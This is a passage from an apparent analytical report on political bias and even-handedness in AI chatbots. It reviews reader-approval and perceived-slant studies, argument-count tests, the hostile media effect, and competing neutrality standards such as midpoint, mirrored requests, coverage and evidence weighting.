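For the one-sided answers, the researchers told GPT-5.4 to state the arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. One answer began, "Ending birthright citizenship does not create a permanent underclass". Participants didn't know which model had written an answer. They also didn't know that anyone had asked for one side only, so they probably read these answers much as they would read a verdict.

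Each participant gave an opinion on four randomly chosen issues, read one answer on each, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the answer and the AI that wrote it. This produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows the average agreement with "I approve of this AI response". "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to the side a person took on the issue, so someone could count as conservative on guns and liberal on labor unions.

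| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These are mean ratings on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, not shares of people. "Agree" counts as 0.75, so a mean of 0.68 is slightly below agreement. People who read an answer that argued against their views gave an average rating close to 0.5, the midpoint, which indicates indifference.

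It is very unlikely that a majority disapproved of one-sided answers, although an average of 0.48 could include many angry readers if others were enthusiastic. If the two sides are equally large, a one-sided answer averages about 0.61 across everyone. A person who disapproves scores an answer at 0.25 or less, so for a majority to have disapproved, almost everyone else would have had to choose "strongly agree". But only 34% of readers gave a one-sided answer an average of 0.75 or more across the seven statements.

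Strong dislike was much rarer. Stray and colleagues found that a reader's average across the seven statements was 0.25 or lower in 14% of cases for one-sided answers, 7% for default answers and 4% for balanced ones. Participants were equally likely to read the answer for their own side or for the other, so about half the readers of one-sided answers disagreed with what they read. Even if all the strong dislike came from that half, only about 28% of them strongly disliked the answer. If the readers who agreed with a one-sided answer strongly disliked it at the same 4% rate as for balanced answers, the figure is about 24%.

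On value questions, these ratings are strong evidence against the single-verdict claim, that most people dislike whatever verdict a model gives. Most people don't strongly dislike even a reply that argues for the other side. The ratings fit the many-verdicts claim better, that most people dislike at least one of a model's many verdicts. If reactions were independent, it would take five one-sided answers, ten default answers or 17 balanced ones before most people had strongly disliked at least one. The real numbers are probably higher, since people who distrust AI in general may dislike every answer they read.

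### What balance costs

People on each side rated balanced answers only 0.06 lower than answers written for their own side, a difference of less than 10%. When the statement they rated was "This AI response is fair", the difference was at most 2%. People evidently prefer to read their own opinion, but they can still recognise a fair answer.

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both, but high scores from both sides were harder to get on abortion and healthcare. Under maximum equal approval, the balanced answer would win on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer would win on more than 15%.

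Conservatives and liberals gave Grok's default answers almost equal scores on average, mainly because its leanings cancelled out. It leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, for example. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer scored at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. A company that looked only at the average gap between conservatives' and liberals' scores would have thought Grok about as neutral as the balanced answers.

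Balance lowered approval only slightly on average, but much more on some questions. On abortion, people who wanted it to be illegal approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the answer written for them. On moving money from the police to social services, the liberal side's approval fell by 14%. Since the balanced answers gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues think these readers objected to hearing from the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Others found it dehumanizing to apply costs and benefits to a moral question. Someone who thinks abortion is killing has an obvious reason to dislike a reply that ends by describing trade-offs.

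Some readers want a model to take a position. One praised Grok for not sugar-coating its answer on gun control. Of the people who strongly liked a one-sided answer, 26% praised it for taking a reasoned stance, compared with 9% of those who strongly liked a balanced one. However, 36% of those who strongly liked a one-sided answer praised it for agreeing with them, and it is easier to admire frankness when you share the opinion. Of the people who strongly liked a balanced answer, 40% said it was impartial even where it disagreed with them. Another participant, who had read Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, had not previously considered that a rise "can hurt people as well".

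Approval was significantly lower when the question was charged, especially for default answers. A model asked "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" has to accept the premise or challenge it, and either choice will annoy some people. Participants were judging replies to a stranger's question. People who had written the question themselves might have minded more if the model challenged it, so the study may underestimate how much charged questions lower approval in ordinary use.

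Participants' opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main division between liberals and conservatives, and most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers even though they answered only four questions. This makes the many-verdicts claim more plausible, because a model that always gave the liberal answer, or always the conservative one, could not satisfy half the country on every question.

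### Which way readers think models lean

In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant instead of approval. They showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers to political questions and asked which way each one leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics.

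Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans and Democrats both thought most of the models leaned left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw a leftward slant in nearly every model's answer. Republicans saw one in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as indistinguishable from neutral.

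One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. A neutral answer from one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

The researchers also told models to be neutral and showed people the new answers, which used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Readers saw less slant in these answers, thought they were better, and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab. A company can therefore make its model seem considerably more neutral by changing its standing instructions, without retraining it.

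The team repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers saw a noticeable leftward slant in every major model except Gemini, with the strongest slant in Grok. Democrats saw a noticeable leftward slant in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers higher than slanted ones, including answers slanted their own way.

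That last result seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues', whose participants gave the highest ratings to answers on their own side. This is probably because Hall's readers decided for themselves which answers were slanted. People may see their own opinions as common sense and mark answers that share them as unslanted, so the "unslanted" answers would include some that readers liked because they agreed with them. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which side each answer would take, so their study is the better guide to what people prefer.

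The two studies' results also differ for Grok, which had the most leftward slant in 2025 but no overall lean in Stray and colleagues' data. The studies tested different versions of the model, which xAI had been retuning.

Perceived slant is different from approval, since few people like a refusal even though it has no slant. Hall also accepts that readers can be wrong, because an accurate answer may not seem neutral and a neutral answer may be inaccurate.

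### Counting arguments instead of asking readers

In June 2026, The Washington Post instead labelled each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Besides the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic results described earlier, The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Gab's Arya in 50% and Grok in 40%. Grok still gave more right-leaning answers than any other model.

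These percentages depended heavily on the test's conditions. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room to present more than one side. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic on the forum LessWrong reran the test and then relaxed its conditions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
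|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most conservatives would reject it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That standard is close to this report's definition of "contested", so the last row is the most relevant.

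The differences between models are also based on very few answers. The critic mentions 180 labels for six models, or 30 answers each, so Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% differ by one answer.

A model can mention both sides and still favour one. The critic used AI models to score the remaining answers again for any preference, and 73% of GPT-5.5's at least slightly favoured the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were moderately left of centre, and 11% were solidly left. In the critic's check, one of the scoring models agreed with the Post on 178 of the 180 original labels, but it is easier to judge whether an answer contains an argument than whether it leans. Hall's team has found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's.

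A count of arguments treats an answer as balanced if it includes a right-leaning argument, even if the next sentence dismisses it, whereas a reader would notice the dismissal. A count also can't show whether readers mind a one-sided answer. By the Post's count, OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six, yet conservatives in Stray and colleagues' study gave GPT's default answers an average of 0.60, on the approving side of the midpoint. The comparison is rough because the model versions, questions and word limits differed.

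Anyone can repeat a count without the expense of recruiting thousands of people, but someone has to decide which positions are left and which are right. The critic notes that scepticism about tariffs now looks left-leaning, though most Republicans used to share it. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. On such questions, the Post's method would reward false balance.

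### The hostile media effect

In the pioneering study of the hostile media effect, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students then rated how the programmes had treated Israel, from 1 (biased against it) through 5 (fair) to 9 (biased in its favour). Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the same broadcasts were biased against it. Students with mixed or neutral feelings gave an average of 3.8, so the coverage may have been slightly unfavourable to Israel.

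Vallone and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. Partisans may agree on what a programme contained but think the truth is so clearly on their side that equal treatment is unfair. They may also perceive the content of the same programme differently. Pro-Israeli students recalled 57% of the references to Israel as unfavourable and 16% as favourable, while pro-Arab students recalled 26% as unfavourable and 42% as favourable. On both sides, students who knew more about the events saw more bias, so better information might not reduce it.

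Partisans do not always see news coverage as biased against their side. After the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers showed newspaper and magazine articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, though few of those people still felt strongly about either man.

In Stray and colleagues' study, the two sides did not regard balanced answers as biased against them, though they would have if the effect applied generally to AI. Balanced answers averaged above 0.60 with both sides, and the pattern was similar for the other statements, including one about bias against the reader's view. There were traces of the effect among the few who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% of whom complained that it was one-sided although it gave both sides equal space. But they amounted to less than 2% of everyone who read one. The reaction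 to balanced answers on abortion also fits the first explanation, since those readers seem to have objected to equal treatment itself.

Hall's data don't show the effect in its full form either, because Democrats saw the models as slanted in their own favour rather than to the right. Republicans saw more leftward slant than Democrats did in the same answers. The ratings can't show whether Republicans exaggerated the slant or Democrats overlooked some of it because they agreed with the answers.

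DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a similar difference between the parties. Their American participants discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which argued against something they believed. Afterwards, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most participants had no strong opinion about its bias. When the researchers first told participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party, both groups saw more bias, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

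How biased a model seems to people therefore depends partly on what they have heard about it. Participants in the two larger studies didn't know whose answers they were reading, so they could not react to a model's reputation. A Republican who has heard for years that ChatGPT is "woke" might see more slant in an answer with OpenAI's name on it.

The failed test with Carter and Reagan supporters is another reason for caution. Stray and colleagues assigned issues at random, so many participants must have rated answers on subjects they cared little about. People who ask a chatbot a political question choose the subject themselves, so the hostile media effect is probably stronger among them.

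### Trust by party

In The Center Square's *Poll* of June 2026, 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Republicans trusted it most, at 39%, compared with 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents. The report says these people trust AI "a great deal", but the figures are high enough that they probably include milder answers. If perceived slant determined trust, Republicans would trust AI least. Independents were also the group least comfortable with using a chatbot to choose a candidate in Verasight's poll. They have no party whose view a model could favour, so unwelcome verdicts are unlikely to explain their distrust.

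Democrats have also become more suspicious of AI companies than Republicans are. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully. Over the same period, the share without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. In between, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, while the chatbots did not become more conservative overall. It seems likely that people's opinions of AI companies follow their opinions of the government more closely than their opinions of the chatbots' answers.

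People can also approve of an answer without trusting the model that wrote it. Stray and colleagues' participants were more willing to say they approved of an answer than that they could trust the AI or would use it again. The three ratings were positively correlated, though, so better answers might increase trust somewhat. The polls were about AI in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of job losses or invented facts rather than politics. The polls are therefore weak evidence that unwelcome verdicts drive people away.

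### Facts, repeated use and other countries

The studies by Stray and colleagues and by Hall's team focused on value questions, so they do not test how people react when a model gives a verdict on a factual dispute, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Hall has said that a model might seem biased because it just states the facts, and his team planned to study this.

DiGiuseppe and Robison come closest to such a test. ChatGPT contradicted their participants on questions where economists largely agree, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and most of those who had received no warning did not strongly believe afterward that it was biased. This is encouraging, but the result may not extend to subjects that people feel more strongly about than the trade deficit, as some parents do about vaccines.

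The studies do not test repeated use either. Stray and colleagues' participants read four answers on four different subjects, from models they could not identify. A conservative might find each of GPT's default answers tolerable and notice only after the tenth that nearly all of them favor the other side. Or regular users might get used to a model's opinions.

All participants in these studies lived in the United States, where opinions on social and economic questions are more closely correlated than in most countries. The American issues also divide fairly neatly into two sides. In a country with three main camps, a balanced answer of the same length would have to present three positions, and each reader would see two-thirds of it given to views she rejects.

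## Whether even-handedness means treating the centre as correct

Some critics think that even a model's balanced answer takes a side. They argue that rejecting both the left's answer and the right's implies that the sensible position is somewhere in between, which is itself a political position. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, say that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the views between left and right are moderate views, which people also dispute.

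The charge of treating the centre as correct fits a reply such as "The government should raise the minimum wage to about $11", which would disappoint people who want $15 as well as people who want no rise. It fits less well when a reply gives the best case for $15 and the best case for no rise, because that reply doesn't recommend $11 and a reader could finish it more convinced of either position.

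A reader who commented on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asked whether a model that scored in the exact middle of a political quiz would be neutral or biased towards centrism. The score alone doesn't show which, because the model could have chosen the moderate option every time, taken strong left-wing positions on half the questions and strong right-wing ones on the rest, or never committed itself. It would be treating the centre as correct only in the first case.

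The answer depends on what a company means by even-handedness. Besides maximum equal approval, which is based on what people on each side approve of, the four main standards are taking the midpoint position, treating mirrored requests alike, covering the range of views, and weighting views by the evidence.

### Standing at the midpoint

Under the midpoint standard, a model is even-handed if its answers fall halfway between the main camps. Political quizzes test this by averaging a model's answers on a left–right scale.

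Inferring that an answer is correct because it lies between two extremes is a fallacy that logicians call the argument from moderation. If one engineer says a bridge can carry ten tonnes and another says thirty, the fact that twenty is halfway between them is no evidence that the bridge can carry twenty.

Averaging can work when people judge separately and their errors run in both directions. In 1906 visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox under those conditions, and the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 1% of the truth. Members of a political camp, however, copy one another, and a camp can move the midpoint by asking for more. Halfway between keeping the federal minimum wage at $7.25 and raising it to $15 is about $11.13. Even if nobody learned anything new about jobs or pay, the midpoint would rise to $13.63 if supporters demanded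 $20 instead, or fall to $7.50 if they stayed at $15 and opponents demanded abolition.

The midpoint is easier to defend on value questions, because people who must live under one law may reasonably settle on a figure that neither side wanted. That gives legislators a reason to accept the compromise, but it doesn't show that the compromise is right, and a model that recommended it would still be giving a verdict.

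The midpoint also moves with time and place. The forum post argues that a model defending birthright citizenship, or opposing the annexation of Greenland, expresses views that most American conservatives held until very recently. It adds that conservatives in most English-speaking countries widely accept government-funded health care, so a model at the centre of Canadian opinion can look left-wing in Texas. A company that followed this standard would have to pick a country and retrain its model whenever the parties changed their positions.

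### Treating mirrored requests alike

Anthropic compares a model's replies with one another instead of placing them on a scale. In its Paired Prompts test, which it automated in November 2025, a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. A second model grades how similar the two replies are in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the model refused.

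The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides alike in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. All these models are now old. The comparison was also not quite fair, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions the others had, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change a model's score.

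This standard doesn't refer to the centre. A model could pass by writing a fierce left-wing essay and an equally fierce right-wing one. Depending on the grader, it might also pass by writing something empty for both sides. When Anthropic regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude marked as uneven because one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed.

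Testers have to decide which requests mirror each other. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) label one topic in each pair as left-wing and the other as right-wing for the grader. Testers who pair the policies of the two American parties treat the parties as opposites of equal standing. If one party adopted an extreme policy, the test would reward a model for helping with it as willingly as with the other party's policy. The choice of pairs therefore reintroduces some of the midpoint standard's dependence on current politics.

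Countries with many parties have no obvious pairs, so *Polistemics* (2026) scored how well models handled information about each German and Dutch party, and measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party. In the baseline condition, the scores for German parties were between 94% and 99%. When information was missing, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others.

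A pair of unequal replies may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since models often answer similar requests differently. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and used control pairs to account for this inconsistency. On an index where higher scores mean less equal treatment, one version of Qwen scored 4.96 on the real pairs and 2.85 on the controls, so more than half of its apparent bias was inconsistency. All seven models scored higher on the real pairs than on the controls, which suggests that they treated some countries differently. Anthropic's published scores do not separate inconsistency from bias in this way.

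### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI published a related test in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that ran from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one, and had a model grade ChatGPT's answers for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond disagreeing about facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
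- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for one side.
- Political refusal: declining to answer without a valid reason.

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount in answers to charged ones, with the most bias on charged liberal questions. It estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any political bias. That figure understates how often political replies are biased, because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of the political replies were biased.

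The list usefully covers manners as well as content, since a model can insult a user while getting every fact right. But none of the five kinds measures whether an answer is true. A reply that treated whether vaccines cause autism as an open question, politely and with equal space for both sides, could score well unless the grader decided that only one viewpoint was legitimate. OpenAI does not say how to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. It also left out answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources matters most, and began with American English, though it says early results from other regions look similar.

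In Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, an education blogger points out another weakness in the design, which is that adding bias to a question changes the question. One of OpenAI's versions asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, which is about people's motives. Another asks for the biggest costs of an open border, which is about the effects of a policy. Fair answers to the two would have little in common.

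### Covering the range of views

A model can also be even-handed by including every reasonable view in its answer. The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this range models cover.

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on what other participants had written. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. An answer's coverage is the share of the question's viewpoints that it covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average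 coverage across all the questions.

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by its share of the public, would give the same answer 0.66.

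This example also shows how much coverage differs from the midpoint standard. The mixed position is closest to a centre, but only one person in twenty held it. A model that gave only that position would have covered one of the six viewpoints.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint on each question would have scored 0.17, and counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would have raised the score only to 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored lower than they would have by satisfying only the largest group on each question. The researchers suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy, because people who share an opinion don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

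Coverage can also conflict with an appearance of neutrality. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with the perceived slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had measured. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but a real link is plausible, because an answer full of specific arguments gives readers more to object to than a bland one that leaves out most people's reasons.

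It is difficult to decide which views count as reasonable. The study follows a definition under which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, any popular mistake would count as reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values, but a company could not choose its users' questions.

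*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring validity as well as coverage. Validity is the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold or regard as defensible. If the public holds four positions on the minimum wage and a model presents those four plus two it made up, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 67%. Measuring validity catches invented views, but a false belief with real supporters still counts as valid unless the people who judge what is defensible exclude it.

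Models may also present a narrower range of views once a user reveals a belief, which is when the missing views would be most useful. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found this narrowing when it compared models' answers with real online discussions.

### Weighting views by the evidence

Wikipedia's policy on due weight requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or with editors. An article on the shape of the Earth therefore need not present a flat Earth as a live possibility. The policy does not favour the middle, and an article can support a position at one end of a dispute if the reliable sources do.

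The BBC's standard is due impartiality, meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject. Under its editorial guidelines, this takes more than a simple balance between opposing views, and it does not require detachment from fundamental democratic principles such as the right to vote. The BBC learned about false balance partly through its mistakes. In 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson claimed on its radio programme *Today*, without challenge, that global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the regulator Ofcom found that this had breached its accuracy rules. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need someone who denied climate change to balance a report, any more than they needed someone to deny the result of a football match.

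On the minimum wage, weighting by evidence gives a different result from splitting the difference. Dube and Lindner's two estimates of the elasticity for restaurants, −0.03 and −0.52, have a midpoint of about −0.28. But the estimate near zero is much more precise, so if an economist trusted both methods equally and their errors were independent, the usual formula would give it more than five times the weight of the other, for an average of about −0.11. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two estimates draw on overlapping data and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez dispute the choices behind the near-zero results. Still, an economist who disagrees with it has to give a reason based on data or method.

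Whoever applies this standard has to decide which sources are reliable. Elon Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and in October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians against eight rules based on Wikipedia's policy, such as covering significant views proportionally and not exaggerating fringe ones. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 30% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased, though Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to socially liberal politicians.

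These ratings may not be a good test of due weight. The models saw one article at a time, so they could judge its tone but had to rely on memory to judge whether it represented the wider sources fairly. When the researchers removed the eight rules from the instructions for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings did not change. Vlahos and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their definition did not favour Wikipedia, but it also suggests that the models were mostly applying a standard of neutrality that did not come from the rules.

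### The minimum wage and the warming climate

The standards are easiest to tell apart when the evidence in a dispute strongly favours one side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for the world's governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. The surface warmed by about 1.06 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and the panel's best estimate of the human contribution was 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Yet in surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, nearly three in ten Americans attribute the warming mostly to natural changes.

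| Standard | Should the government raise the minimum wage? | What has caused recent warming? |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Yes, to about $11 | Half human activity, half natural changes |
| Mirrored requests | Equally good essays for and against, when asked | Equally good essays for human and for natural causes, when asked |
| Coverage | The case for abolition, $7.25, $15 and $20 | Human causes, natural causes and a mixture |
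| Evidence | The dispute over job losses, with the trade-off left open | Human activity, for essentially all of it |

On the minimum wage, only the midpoint standard produces a verdict. The other three standards produce answers that differ in length and emphasis, but a model could satisfy all three in one reply.

On warming, a model that took the midpoint between the two camps would be plainly wrong. It would attribute half of the 1.06 °C, or 0.53 °C, to humans, which is well below the panel's likely range. This is worse than ordinary false balance, because the model would state as fact a figure that neither camp believes.

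Mirrored requests cause trouble only for some tasks. If a user wants a debate speech arguing that the warming is natural, a model can make it as polished as the speech for the other side, and the user knows what he asked for. But Anthropic's test also includes requests to evaluate the evidence for a position. An honest model would find much stronger evidence for human causes, and a grader looking for similar strength of evidence might mark it down. To avoid rewarding false balance, testers have to leave such pairs out or tell the grader that the evidence is unequal, and either way they rely on the evidence standard.

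A coverage test rewards a model for including the natural explanation, because many people believe it. As with maximum equal approval, an answer that also explained why scientists reject it would pass only if those people still felt mostly represented, and many would not.

The evidence standard avoids false balance on warming, but it does little to settle whether higher pay is worth fewer jobs. An editor who gave each opinion on that trade-off as much space as newspapers and academics do would reproduce their political leanings. Models may do something similar. A 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, cited in the forum post, found that training models to prefer true statements also tended to make them lean modestly to the left.

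### If complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues doubt that any standard can be completely neutral. Besides their point about moderate views, they argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. They add that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Finally, they argue that no one can confirm that a model is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know.

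The most serious argument is that balance favours inaction. Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 since 2009, so if balanced answers kept voters undecided, they might help the side that wants no change. But this claim about how answers affect people would need evidence, and it does not make the middle position correct. The side that benefits from inaction also differs from issue to issue. A reply that left readers undecided about abolishing a programme would help the programme's supporters.

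Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. For a whole system, a company can give everyone the same answers, match each user's outlook, or publish the system's leanings, perhaps on something like a nutrition label. Across society, people can compare a variety of biased models.

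Each of these has a drawback. Presenting every view can overload readers or create false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". In their own tests, they also found false balance on moral questions. They turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, which they decided a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave several viewpoints in 69% of cases and avoided the question in another 17%, while GPT-4o answered directly in 65%. The BBC's exemption for democratic principles would permit the direct answers. A company that follows Fisher and colleagues on these questions has to admit that it has taken a position, though few of its users will mind.

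Raz's point seems right, and it weakens the charge that even-handedness really means treating the centre as correct. A model that helps both sides equally well is closer to neutral than one that doesn't, even if nobody can say what perfect neutrality would be.

### Models that grade models

Most of these tests use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of replies was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This shows that the models grade consistently, but two models that learned from similar text could make the same mistakes.

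Language models used as graders do not always agree with each other. In the comparison of encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles as neutral and Claude only 25%. A company could make its product look much better or worse by changing the grader.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, also object that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". They propose having outside experts from across the political spectrum write the standards and label a set of examples, then building an automated grader that reproduces those labels. Two experts who applied the standards separately had an agreement score of 0.72 on whether a reply was neutral, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less, at 0.65, on which way the biased replies leaned. The automated grader reproduced the experts' final decisions on neutrality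 fairly well, scoring 0.86 out of 1.

This answers the complaint about independence better than the complaint about models. The automated grader is still a model, and a panel of experts can have its own leanings, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. They showed that models without expert guidance were much worse at spotting poor sources, but did not run the same comparison for neutrality. Several of them work for Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in concluding that AI companies need outside graders.

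### The same request in another language

If the political centre differs between countries, the answers a model presents as neutral might differ between languages. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. They didn't ask for a particular stance.

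All four models wrote more favourably about China-related issues in Chinese. The share of DeepSeek's texts that were entirely positive rose from 11% to 30%, and Llama's rose from 7% to 17%. American models were also more critical on Chinese issues, and Chinese models were more critical on American ones. Overall, the language of the request made slightly more difference than the model's origin. A user who switched from a Chinese model to an American one but kept writing in Chinese would therefore avoid only part of the slant.

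In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination, they had the model write passages for a position, against it, and under a neutral instruction, then calculated where the neutral passages fell between the model's own two extremes. Only 12% of the variation in this neutral point was systematic. The rest came from differences among requests in the same language on the same topic, so the exact wording of a request mattered far more than its language or the model. Language accounted for about 62% of the systematic part and the choice of model for 12% of it, but no language was consistently to one side, because the shifts depended on the topic.

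A neutral point away from the middle isn't necessarily a fault, since the balance of evidence may not be in the middle either. A neutral point that moves when the language changes is harder to justify. The causes of global warming are the same in Thai and in English, so an answer based on evidence should be too. On value questions, a model that covers the range of views may reasonably include different ones for Thai readers.

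Amayuelas and colleagues also used Anthropic's method on their passages for and against each position. The grader judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When a pair was uneven, the model had usually given more help to the side in favour. Two other graders found fewer uneven pairs but the same pattern across topics. The positions on climate change concerned environmental policies rather than the cause of warming, so unequal evidence would not fully justify the difference. People who ask for the case against a policy on these subjects therefore tend to get a weaker case than people who ask for the case in favour, and switching models or languages will not reliably fix that.

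### A different standard for each kind of question

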